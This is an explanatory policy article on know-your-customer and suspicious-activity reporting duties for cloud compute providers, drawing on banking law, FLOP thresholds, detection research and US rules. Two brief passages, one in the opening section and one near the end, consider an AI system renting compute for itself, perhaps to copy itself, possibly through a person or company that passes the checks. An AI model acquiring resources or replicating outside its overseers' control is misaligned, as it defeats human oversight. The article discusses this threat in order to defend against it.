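# Suspicious activity reporting by compute providers, modeled on anti-money-laundering law

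## The banking model and the 2023 proposal for compute providers

Suspicious activity reporting by compute providers is a proposed duty on companies that rent out the chips used to train advanced AI. Such a company would have to know who its customers are and tell the government about the ones that look dangerous. The idea comes from anti-money-laundering (AML) law, which requires banks to check their customers' identity, monitor their accounts and report suspicious transactions. No US law yet imposes such a duty on cloud companies.

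In October 2023, Janet Egan of Harvard Kennedy School and Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI published a detailed version of the idea in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They proposed that the US government require compute providers to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks on anyone renting enough computing power to train a leading AI model, and to report the high-risk cases.

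The 2023 proposal started from a gap in US export controls. Since October 2022 the US had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, mainly to keep them from strengthening China's military. The controls covered the physical chips, so a Chinese company that could not buy them could still rent them over the internet from an American cloud company, which had no obligation to verify who was renting.

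A bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have closed the loophole by banning such remote access. Egan and Heim thought a blanket ban would be a mistake because American cloud companies would lose business and Chinese developers would turn to their own chips or other suppliers. They also argued that renting gives the US more control than selling does. Once a chip has left the country, the US government can't recall it or see how it is used, and a buyer can pool it with others. A provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any moment and already knows how much computing each customer uses.

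Their second reason was safety at home. They worried that "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems, might help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Training one takes so much computing power that providers are well placed to identify who is doing it. Checks by providers could later help to enforce safety rules, or to test whether the leading developers were keeping the voluntary commitments they had made to the White House that year. In a footnote, Egan and Heim also considered an AI system that tries to acquire its own computing power, perhaps to copy itself. Providers could make this harder by serving only verified legal entities.

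Egan and Heim credited Microsoft with an earlier call for KYC in AI, which its president, Brad Smith, made in May 2023 alongside a company blueprint for governing AI. Microsoft is one of the biggest cloud providers, so the duty would fall on its own business as well as its rivals'.

*Compute* means the processing power, and the hardware behind it, used to train and run AI models. In a *training run*, a model learns from data, using many chips for weeks or months. Researchers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Because FLOP measures total operations rather than speed (FLOP per second), a modest cluster of chips running for a year can perform as many FLOP as a large one running for a month. A *compute provider* is usually a cloud company. Most US proposals use the legal category "infrastructure as a service"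 (IaaS), meaning rented processing, storage and networks on which the customer runs its own software. Egan and Heim left open a wider definition that would include hardware suppliers and technology companies training models on their own chips.

### How a bank gets to know its customer

Banks' duties come from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which Congress expanded in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, receives the banks' reports and enforces the rules.

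Before opening an account, a bank must collect the customer's name, address, identification number and, for an individual, date of birth, according to the FDIC, the federal agency that insures bank deposits. The bank must then form a reasonable belief that it knows the customer's true identity.

When the customer is a company, the bank must also identify the people behind it, its *beneficial owners*. They are defined in *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*, part of the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations. The definition covers every individual who owns 25 percent or more of the company, directly or through other companies, plus one person with significant responsibility for running it. That makes between one and five people. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026), a guide to customer due diligence, gives an example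 with two holding companies between the customer and its owners. Betty indirectly owns 20 percent of the customer through the first and 16⅔ percent through the second. Her total is 36⅔ percent, so the bank must identify her. It doesn't have to identify Carl and Diane, who have 16⅔ percent each.

The bank does not have to investigate the ownership structure itself and may accept what the customer's representative tells it, unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on the answer. It must still verify the identity of each person named, though a photocopied driver's license can be enough. A front company with tidy paperwork and a plausible director could pass all of these checks, which also appear in proposals for AI chips.

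Next the bank has to understand what the customer wants the account for and build a risk profile from that. The type of account may be enough to build the profile of a low-risk customer. If the customer is riskier, the bank does more, such as asking what activity to expect, monitoring the account more closely, or asking about owners with stakes below 25 percent. Monitoring continues for as long as the relationship lasts, and the profile helps the bank notice activity that is unusual for that customer.

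Some of these banking rules are changing. In February 2026 FinCEN let banks stop repeating the ownership check each time an existing customer opens another account. On November 17 it proposed adding that relief to the rule itself, with comments due by January 19, 2027, according to the law firm WilmerHale's client alert *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). FinCEN's April proposal, *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), would reform banks' compliance programs more broadly.

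### Reports by suspicion and reports by size

Banks send FinCEN two quite different kinds of report, and proposals for compute tend to mix them.

The better known is the suspicious activity report (SAR). Under the U.S. Code, at 31 USC 5318(g), the Treasury Secretary may require financial institutions to report suspicious transactions. FinCEN put that power to use for banks in 1996, in *Amendment to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations; Requirement To Report Suspicious Transactions*. The version now in force, the eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, applies to transactions that involve or add up to at least $5,000. A bank must file if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any of the following:

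- the money comes from crime, or the transaction is meant to hide that it does;
- the customer designed the transaction to evade the Bank Secrecy Act's own requirements;
- the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or is out of character for this customer, and the bank has looked into the facts and found no reasonable explanation.

"Reason to suspect" is the demanding part, because a bank cannot excuse itself by saying that nobody there became suspicious. The last item on the list is also demanding, because the bank must know the customer well enough to recognize what would be out of character and must look for an innocent explanation before it files.

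The bank must file the report within 30 calendar days of first detecting the facts. If it has no suspect by then, it may take another 30 days to identify one, but it must file within 60 days of detection. If a crime is still going on, the bank must also telephone law enforcement immediately. It must keep a copy of the report and the supporting documents for five years, and provide the documents to FinCEN, law enforcement or its examiners on request.

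Nobody at the bank may tell the customer about the report. A bank that receives a subpoena for a SAR must refuse to produce it and notify FinCEN. FinCEN and four other federal agencies explain in their *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026) that a leak could alert suspects, discourage banks from filing and endanger the people who file. A bank may still ask the customer where the money came from, or explain that it is closing the account over suspected fraud, as long as it does not reveal that a SAR exists.

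In return, the bank and its staff are protected from liability to the customer for making the report or for not telling the customer about it. The protection also covers voluntary reports, including those below the $5,000 floor. Without it, a bank with a doubtful case would have to weigh the risk of a lawsuit for reporting against the risk of a penalty for not reporting.

The other kind of report, the *threshold report*, doesn't require suspicion. Under the eCFR's *Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency*, a bank must report every cash transaction above $10,000, with some exceptions, and under the eCFR's *Filing of reports*, it must file the report within 15 days. A car dealer who deposits $12,000 from legitimate sales triggers a report just as a drug dealer would. The bank isn't accusing the customer of anything and doesn't have to use judgment to produce the report. The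 two kinds of report also support each other, because a customer who splits a large deposit into small ones to stay under $10,000, a practice called structuring, avoids the threshold report but gives the bank grounds for a SAR.

A rule requiring compute providers to report every training run above a certain number of FLOP would be a form of threshold reporting. The provider would only need to measure usage and calculate the total FLOP, and the government would receive reports on reputable developers as well as smugglers' front companies. Reporting customers whose behavior makes no sense is harder, because someone at the provider needs to know what normal AI development looks like.

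### What Egan and Heim proposed

Under Egan and Heim's scheme, customers whose compute use crosses a threshold enter the know-your-customer (KYC) process, but crossing it does not by itself trigger a report. They suggested setting the threshold at about the amount of compute used to train the leading models of the day, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2. A provider could calculate each customer's total from the chip-hours it already bills for, without looking at the customer's code or data. Only a handful of models would have met the threshold in 2023. GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train, so the paperwork would fall on companies able to afford it.

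Egan and Heim accepted that their proposed threshold would miss some dangerous work. Small specialized models can already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons, but they left those models to other safeguards because a threshold low enough to catch them would give the government too much information to handle and burden the whole industry.

Egan and Heim wanted the government to review the compute threshold regularly with industry. They cited estimates that the compute used in training was doubling every six to twelve months. If that continued for three years, the largest runs would be 8 to 64 times the size of those in 2023, and a threshold fixed at GPT-4's level would cover many models well behind the most advanced ones. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, since they let a developer reach the same capability with fewer FLOP. Regular review is sensible, but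 it leaves the hardest number in the scheme to be negotiated later.

Above the threshold, the provider would run checks similar to a bank's. It would collect the customer's registration documents and the names of its directors and beneficial owners, check them against government registries, and ask in general terms what the compute was for. If the customer planned to rent the compute to someone else, the provider might have to check that party too. It would monitor usage at a high level for signs that the project had changed, and keep records of the customers it had served or turned away.

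To deal with shell companies, Egan and Heim counted partly on a rule, due to start in January 2024, that would require companies registered in the US to report their owners to FinCEN. The Trump administration has since eliminated most of that reporting, as Sanneh reported in *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements* (2026). Banks must still ask company customers who owns them. A compute provider under a similar duty could ask too, but it would have far fewer government records to check the answer against.

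The reporting duty comes next. The government would define "high-risk" profiles, and providers would report customers who matched one. Egan and Heim offered these factors for a profile:

- the customer is on the US Treasury's sanctions list, or on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organizations to which companies may not export controlled goods without a license;
- export controls bar it from getting advanced AI chips for some other reason;
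- it has strong links to a "country of concern", judged by where its owners are based, the ties of its board, its managers' current posts at research institutions there, the origin of its internet addresses, or large flows of data to or from the country;
- it comes from a country on the high-risk list of the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets AML standards (in August 2023 these were North Korea, Iran and Myanmar);
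- the source of its money is unclear;
- it asks for far more compute than developers typically use for the leading models.

This differs considerably from a SAR. A bank files one when its own staff find something they cannot explain, without an official having told them exactly what to look for. Here the government describes what to report and the provider looks for matches. Someone must still decide when links to a country are "strong", but the provider's own suspicion matters much less. Cloud companies have no tradition of financial-crime investigation to draw on, so a list may suit them better. It is also easier to follow and audit than an instinct, though it can only cover dangers that somebody has already thought of.

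Most of the factors also concern who the customer is, and only the last concerns the computing. An American company with American owners and known investors could train an alarming model without matching any of them, unless its order was very large. A very large order is a poor sign of wrongdoing, because the next leading model will probably need more compute than the current ones did, so this factor would often flag the best-known laboratories for their expected work. It makes more sense as a way for the government to learn of a coming jump in capability, which Egan and Heim also wanted, but requiring a report on every order above a compute threshold would do that better. Under their proposal, the provider reports high-risk customers and only keeps records on the rest, so officials would not automatically get a list of everyone training at the frontier.

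The monitoring duties do involve something closer to a bank's suspicion, since a provider watches for use that does not fit the customer's stated purpose. In its short explainer of the scheme, BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, makes such a mismatch its example of a reportable case: a developer uses much more compute than its declared project needs. Egan and Heim treated a mismatch as a reason to reassess the customer, but left open whether it should also be enough for a report.

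The 2023 proposal also left out several of the rules that make suspicious activity reports work. It set no filing deadline and did not address whether a provider could tell a customer about a report, or whether the customer could sue over one. The only legal protection it considered was for providers that share information with each other to catch evasion, because that sharing might otherwise break antitrust law.

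Egan and Heim argued that the government should be able to order a provider to pause or stop service to any customer that violates the scheme, a power that export controls on physical chips cannot offer. They also wanted real penalties for providers that deliberately failed in their duties. They had in mind the early history of the Bank Secrecy Act, whose reporting rules regulators barely enforced until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. They also suggested paying rewards to employees who report violations, as the financial sector does.

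The 2023 proposal would create a new unit in the Commerce Department to run the scheme, drawing on the experience of FinCEN and on the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that handles export controls. BIS would change its rules so that providers needed a license to supply above-threshold compute to any organization on the Entity List. For legal authority, the proposal looked first to a 2021 executive order by President Trump, which had told Commerce to make infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers verify the identity of foreign customers. Light checks could apply to every cloud account, and thorough checks only to those above the threshold. Covering companies that train on their own chips would probably require a new order.

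Egan and Heim thought their proposal would not work for long if the US acted alone, because customers who valued privacy could move to providers in countries with looser rules. Banking has the Financial Action Task Force to keep national rules roughly consistent, and they wanted a similar body for compute. They suggested starting with diplomacy toward Europe and Japan, but noted that the US could eventually threaten to withhold chips from countries that refused.

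The scheme covered only the development of models. Egan and Heim excluded inference, the running of trained models, from the paper's scope, but said that overseeing it might later become a policy tool. They therefore did not design the checks for a customer who downloads or steals a trained model and rents chips to run it on a large scale.

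## What a provider can see and what would trigger a report

Egan and Heim's scheme works only if a provider can learn enough about its customers without reading their code or data. Anyone who wants thousands of connected AI chips usually has to reserve them in advance and negotiate with a sales team, so the provider knows the type and number of chips, the network that links them and the length of the contract before the work begins. Through billing, the provider then keeps a running total of chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours the customer had them.

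*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what else providers record, based on privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers. Providers keep names, payment details and internet addresses, much of which a customer can fake. Records of which chips a customer used, and for how many hours, are very hard to fake because they come from the provider's own systems. Providers also measure power use and the traffic between machines to keep their clusters running well, and some record how busy each chip's cores and memory are.

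Providers design their services so that staff cannot normally inspect a customer's code, training data or model settings, and they promise to access them only for maintenance or when legally compelled. *Confidential computing* builds this protection into the chip by processing code and data in a sealed area that the provider's own software cannot read. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, supports it. Providers can still see chip-hours and power use.

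Heim and colleagues hoped that confidential computing could also help oversight. The hardware could certify one fact about a job, such as which safety test the customer ran, without revealing anything else. In 2024 developers had not yet fully proved this in commercial use. Without such certification, a provider can ask what a customer is using the computing for but has trouble checking the answer.

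### Counting the FLOP

A provider can estimate the size of a job with one multiplication:

FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × utilization × seconds

*Utilization* is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

Suppose a customer rents 100,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of about 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, the figure in California's AI safety law, SB 53. At peak speed, the chips would together perform about 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day. Egan and Heim wanted warnings when a customer reached 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and a cutoff by the provider for anyone who reached it without passing the KYC checks.

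| | Provider's count at peak speed | Real total at 40 percent utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent warning | about day 6 | about day 15 |
| 80 percent warning | about day 9 | about day 23 |
| Threshold | about day 12 | about day 29 |

A provider that knows only the chips and hours used has to assume the chips ran at peak speed. This helps with early warning, since the provider's count reaches the threshold 17 days before the run does. But it is a poor basis for a report, because a customer who stops after three weeks will have triggered both warnings and passed the threshold by the provider's count after performing only about 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

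An H100's peak speed is about twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with the 16-bit numbers assumed in the figure above. A provider that wants never to undercount must assume the faster speed, and its count would then reach 10^26 operations in about six days.

Providers can narrow the gap with power readings or measurements from the chips, such as counts of completed instructions. Heim and colleagues point out that even the measured total is an upper limit on the compute used for any single training run, because the customer may have used some of it for other work. Egan and Heim estimated that developing a model, including experiments, takes two to four times as much compute as the training run alone.

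Egan and Heim predicted a "bimodal" pattern with few borderline cases, in which most customers would stay far below the threshold and a few would go far above it. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, gives figures that put this in doubt. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train (3 percent of a 10^26 threshold), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 (38 percent), and OpenAI's GPT-5 took an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 (66 percent), which falls between the two warning levels.

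Nearly all cloud customers are probably far below the threshold, so three famous models are not representative of them. But the leading developers, whom the scheme is mainly about, could be above or below it depending on what is counted. If GPT-5's development also took two to four times its training compute, the total was 1.3 to 2.6 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold even though no single run reached it. A rule would have to state whether it counts all the compute a customer rents or only its largest run.

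More efficient training adds to the difficulty. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a third each year. If that continues for two years, a developer could match a model trained today with 10^26 FLOP using about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and set off neither warning.

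Reinforcement learning makes it less clear what to count. The model produces many answers and learns from their scores. Producing the answers is inference, the same operation a chatbot uses to answer users, but here it is part of training.

### Telling training from inference

A company that serves a popular chatbot from 100,000 chips would cross the threshold without training anything. Egan and Heim's scheme covers only development, so the provider needs some way to distinguish developing a model from serving one.

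Training and inference use hardware differently. In a large training run, thousands of chips repeatedly compute together and exchange results for days or months. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as a fairly steady load near full power, while inference varies irregularly with users' requests. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centers in which training left only about 3 percent of power capacity unused and inference about 21 percent. Training also tends to produce heavy traffic between machines and little traffic to the internet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes number format as a less reliable signal, because some developers use low precision to train large models as well as to run them.

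In 2024, Heim and colleagues cited classifiers that identified AI jobs with 95 percent accuracy, but researchers had mostly tested them on jobs they had run themselves, on a few kinds of hardware. Heim and colleagues also thought a 5 percent error rate might be too high when a mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Accuracy has since improved. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips provide every second, including power, temperature and memory use. None of them reveals code or data. Across 1,404 runs on nine chip models, their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of the other work as training. On the hardest disguised jobs, which were of a kind it had not been trained on, its accuracy was only 43 to 87 percent.

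It did better on disguised training that used several chips, catching at least 99.6 percent. But the largest of those tests used eight chips, and a frontier run uses tens of thousands. Rahman and Tajdari also had no category for reinforcement learning among their training jobs, though it seems the kind of training most likely to be confused with inference.

With a false alarm rate of 3.1 percent, the classifier could flag more honest customers than dishonest ones. Suppose a provider hosts 1,000 large jobs that customers have declared as inference, and ten of them are really training. The classifier would probably catch all ten, but would also flag about 30 honest customers. Seferis and Fist would accept this, arguing that very few companies can afford frontier training, so unnecessary inspections do little harm compared with a missed run.

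Whether they are right depends on what the provider does after a flag. Thirty mistakes are tolerable if the provider first asks the customer for an explanation, but much harder to defend if each one becomes a report to the government. Heim and colleagues sensibly suggested that the provider verify the customer's identity, ask the customer to declare what the chips are for, compare the declaration with the classifier's result, and investigate where the two disagree or the result is unclear.

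Some researchers want a detection method that doesn't depend on trusting the company running the chips, which matters for developers with their own data centers. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether metering a whole building's power is enough. The method identifies training by its cycle of computing and communicating, which repeats about once a second. It detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs in five-minute observations, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. The best disguise tested escaped detection in 13 percent of day-long observations, but in small-scale training it required 93 to 267 percent more compute to get the same result.

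Those figures come from simulated power data, and other equipment with a similar rhythm can set off the detector. Kimpson and colleagues also assumed that one job uses 90 percent of the building's AI computing power, so a cloud data center with many customers would be harder to monitor from outside. A provider has an advantage because it can measure each customer's machines separately. Kimpson and colleagues report that Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97 percent accuracy in 2026 with a probe on a chip's power cables.

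### What would look suspicious

Besides the size and type of work, a provider would watch for Egan and Heim's other warning signs. These resemble the signs that make a bank suspicious, and most have an innocent explanation that the provider would need to rule out.

| Warning sign | What the provider might notice | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Use that does not fit the stated purpose | A customer that declared a chatbot service runs its chips like a training cluster | It has begun adapting a model of its own |
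| Unclear funding | The bill is far larger than the company's known income or investment | A new investor wants privacy |
| Links to a listed organization or country of concern | Owners' or directors' other posts, internet addresses, large data transfers | An international company has an ordinary office there |
| Sudden growth | A contract change or a jump in chip-hours beyond the declared project | The product has become popular |

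Use that doesn't match the customer's stated purpose is the most promising of these triggers, because a provider can compare the stated purpose with its own measurements. This works only if the statement is precise, since a customer that says it needs chips for "AI research" can do almost anything without contradicting itself. The declaration would have to name the kind of work and its expected size, and the customer would have to update it when plans change.

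Assessing a customer's funding and foreign links takes a different skill, closer to a bank's. A provider already has payment records, but it would also have to ask where the money came from and judge the answer. Egan and Heim suggested that a customer who could not explain its funding might lose access.

Growth is weak evidence by itself, since successful AI companies grow quickly. It would be stronger evidence combined with another sign, for example when a small company with no known product and no clear investor suddenly orders thousands of chips.

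### Splitting the work

Compute customers could use structuring just as bank customers do. Egan and Heim note that evasion at banks increased after regulators began enforcing the reporting rules in 1985, and that Congress eventually made structuring a crime in itself.

A developer could divide a training run among several accounts or providers so that each part stays below the threshold. A provider can fairly easily catch a run split among accounts on its own service, because it can see all its clusters and probably already looks for customers who open extra accounts to get around its terms of service. If the run is split among different providers, no single provider can see the total compute used.

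Egan and Heim proposed that providers share information. To settle whether this would violate antitrust law, they wanted the Commerce Department to publish guidance with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Justice Department and the FTC had set a precedent in 2014, when they said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

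Egan and Heim also suggested *private set intersection*, a cryptographic method that lets two providers find the names on both their customer lists without revealing the others. It works only if both lists identify the customer in the same way. A developer that used a differently named company with each provider would not show up unless the providers also compared beneficial owners.

Heim and colleagues thought that the scale of frontier training would discourage developers from splitting a run across providers. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times the compute of the last one, so if the threshold is just above today's models, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below it at each one. This is a good argument for very large runs, but not for a run only slightly above the threshold.

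Seferis and Fist describe how a regulator could use shared records to detect training runs split into smaller jobs. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, and that all of them verify customers and report large jobs. The regulator would add up the compute used by a customer's consecutive jobs, and by any simultaneous jobs that exchange a lot of data. To catch the smaller jobs, providers would flag any of about 10^24 FLOP or more, a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold.

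They would also limit the rate of computing, so that a developer could not avoid notice by spreading a run over many short rentals. The limit would be low enough that a frontier run below it would take three to four years, by which time the model would be out of date. For a run of 10^26 FLOP over three years, the limit would be about 1.06 × 10^18 FLOP per second, the peak output of fewer than 1,100 H100s. A limit that low would probably apply to many companies with no plans for a frontier model.

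Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is probably feasible, but they base this on reasoning and did not test it on real cloud records. Their method fails if developers learn to train at separate sites that exchange almost no data. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) finds that newer training methods already make structuring much more feasible, and that detecting it will be hard unless providers share information. Rahman recommends additional safeguards, including chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblowing. A split run is not proof of evasion, because developers can also spread a run over several sites for legitimate reasons, such as when no single site has enough electricity.

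### Knowing who the customer is

A provider or regulator can add up a customer's jobs only if it knows that they belong to the same customer. A shell company, which exists on paper but has little or no business of its own, can hide that connection. Heim and Egan note in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that even blocking access by country depends on sufficient checks of the end user.

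Egan and Heim relied partly on the federal registry of company owners, little of which is left. In an interim rule of March 21, FinCEN (2025) removed the reporting duty for companies formed in the US and kept it only for companies formed abroad that had registered to do business there. The exemption includes US companies with foreign owners, as Foley & Lardner's *FinCEN Removes Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies and U.S. Persons* (2025) points out. In *FinCEN eliminates beneficial ownership reporting requirements* (2025), Davis Polk expected the final rule to be much the same.

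This is a serious loss for compute because someone abroad who wanted to rent chips without attracting attention could set up a US company, which would not have to tell FinCEN who owned it.

As a backup, Egan and Heim proposed that government investigators spot-check the companies that rent the most compute. Heim and colleagues suggested that providers adopt the tougher checks banks use for risky customers, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the owners. Both measures are expensive. They are realistic for a few dozen very large customers, but not for every customer that rents a thousand chips, so the low limits that help catch structuring also make it harder to check each customer properly.

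Egan and Heim also propose identity checks as a safeguard against an AI system that tries to rent compute for itself. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so such a customer might never come near a training threshold. The light check on every account would therefore matter more here than the thorough check on the largest ones. An AI system could still rent chips through a person or company that passed the check, but investigators could then find that customer's name in the provider's records.

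## US rules and bills on reporting cloud customers

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large AI model, but it never finalized the rule. Since then, the executive branch has used export controls to try to limit China's access to rented chips. In Congress, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, want to let cloud companies report suspicious customers voluntarily.

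Four texts from this period provide for some kind of report about the people using rented chips.

| | Proposed rule, January 2024 | Chip-license rule, January 2026 | Gottheimer's draft bill, January 2026 | Cloud Security Act, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | US cloud providers, and foreign resellers through them | The company applying to export chips | US cloud providers | Cloud providers that choose to |
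| About whom | Foreign customers | Remote users with ties to eight listed places, including China | Customers associated with certain foreign entities | Customers associated with US adversaries |
| Trigger | Knowledge that the customer's job could train a large model useful for cyberattacks | A license application | Any use of the service | Suspected misuse |
| To whom | Commerce | BIS, part of Commerce | Intelligence agencies and the federal cybersecurity agency | Commerce |
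| By when | 15 days | Before export | Left to later regulations | No deadline |
| Legal protection | None | None | None | An exception to the Stored Communications Act |
| Status | Never finalized | In force | Replaced by the June bill | Introduced in the House |

None of the four measures covers an American customer with American owners. They address Egan and Heim's worry about China, but the government would learn nothing from them about a dangerous training run at an American laboratory.

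### The 2024 proposed rule

The Commerce Department's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would have carried out two executive orders. President Trump's Executive Order 13984, from January 2021, called for identity checks on foreign customers because foreign hackers were renting American servers to attack American targets. Egan and Heim had looked to this order for legal authority. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, called for a report whenever a foreign person used an American cloud provider to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

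Before opening an account, even a free trial, a provider would have had to find out whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. If they were, the rest of the rule would not have applied to that account. Otherwise, the provider would have had to collect each foreign customer's or owner's name, address, email address, telephone number and means of payment, verify their identity, and record the IP address and time of each login. It would have had to keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or was last used, and certify its program to Commerce every year. Foreign resellers would have had to run the same checks.

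The exemption for US persons left a gap. Any company organized under US law counted as a US person. The provider had to identify the company's beneficial owners, but using the same 25 percent ownership cutoff as banks. Five foreign investors with 20 percent each could own a Delaware company run by an American, and the provider would find no foreign beneficial owner.

The part of the rule most like a bank's monitoring was optional. Commerce could exempt a provider from the identity checks if the provider ran a program to detect "red flags" for cyberattacks, such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity. The provider could respond by contacting the customer, closing the account or notifying law enforcement, or decide that no response was necessary.

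Even a provider with this exemption would have had to report large training runs under section 7.308. The duty would have applied when the provider had "knowledge" of a transaction by, for or on behalf of a foreign person that could result in the training of a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The rule took its definition of knowledge from export-control law, which includes awareness that something is highly probable. Under that definition, a company that deliberately avoids the facts can still be found to have knowledge.

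The rule set no minimum model size, and Commerce planned to set the technical conditions later. Until then, Order 14110's interim definition covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster in a single data center with a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. A developer that split its training run between two data centers could have stayed outside this definition however many operations it used.

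Commerce gave four examples of reportable transactions. In one, a foreign company signs a contract to train a qualifying model on an American provider's machines. In another, the provider invests in a foreign company, pays partly in computing credits, and has reason to believe the company will use them to train such a model. In a third, a project becomes reportable midway because changes to the training or new findings about the model bring the model within the definition. In the last, an American company trains a model for a foreign client in a building owned by someone else, and the company, not the building's owner, has to report.

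The provider had 15 calendar days to file. A foreign reseller had 15 days to report to its American provider, which had to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. If Commerce asked for more information, the provider had another 15 days to answer.

The report would contain the customer's identity and payment details, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and the type of AI chip. It would also describe how the customer protected its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and list any breach in the past four years that gave someone unauthorized access to weights or source code.

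A provider would almost always have to ask a customer about its past breaches, so the customer would usually know about the report. The provider's identification program also had to cover how it would notify customers when it disclosed their identifying information. Banks must keep SARs secret from customers, but openness makes more sense here because this is essentially a threshold report on foreign customers.

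A violation of the rule could bring a fine of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Failing to report a $50 million training contract could therefore cost a provider $100 million. Willful violations carried up to 20 years in prison. Banks are protected from customers' lawsuits over filing suspicious activity reports, but the rule gave providers no similar protection.

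On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked Order 14110, which contained the instruction behind section 7.308. His own 2021 order remained in force, so Commerce still had a basis for the identity checks. But AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025. Gottheimer's January 2026 draft would have required Commerce to start over with new regulations.

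### The export-control route

BIS does not consider cloud computing services to be exports, as *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026) explains. It therefore has no general power to require a license when a Chinese company rents chips. BIS has worked around this by regulating the chips themselves and some of the help Americans give in using them.

In January 2025, BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* added a red flag to the agency's guidance for exporters, covering cloud services that help train certain advanced models for companies headquartered in specified countries. A company that sees a red flag is supposed to investigate before going ahead, but the red flag does not by itself require a report. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and has since rescinded most of it.

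That same month, BIS warned in new guidance that a company might need a license to supply advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider that would train AI models for a Chinese company, if the supplier knew the models would be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Americans who supported such training might need a license too. This gives a provider a reason to ask who a customer is and what its model is for. If the answers are troubling, the provider can turn the customer away or apply for a license, but the guidance created no duty to report.

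BIS collects some users' names under a rule it published in the Federal Register (2026) on January 15, 2026. The rule allows BIS to consider, case by case, licenses to sell chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 to China. The buyer must run "rigorous" KYC checks to prevent unauthorized remote access, and the application must describe them. The applicant must also list remote users who are located in, or whose ultimate parent company is in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.

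The buyer in China does the checks here, and it may have little reason to be strict. The list is also part of the license application, so it covers the users expected before the chips arrive and is a poor way to detect a customer whose behavior changes later.

Three days earlier, the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22. The bill would give BIS the power it lacks to require licenses for remote access to controlled technology and to penalize violations. BIS would learn about the customer from the license application before the work began, and it could make later reports a condition of the license, though the bill would not directly require suspicious activity reports. The bill still needs the Senate's approval.

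In June 2026 BIS confirmed that its license requirements for advanced chips apply to Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they operate. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) advises exporters to trace customers' ultimate beneficial owners, and notes that genuine data center operators could keep using chips they already had.

BIS went much further in November with an interim rule on data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies. In its press release, BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around chip restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), since November 19 a company has needed a license to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows the chips will go into a data center providing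 "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a data center starts serving such customers later.

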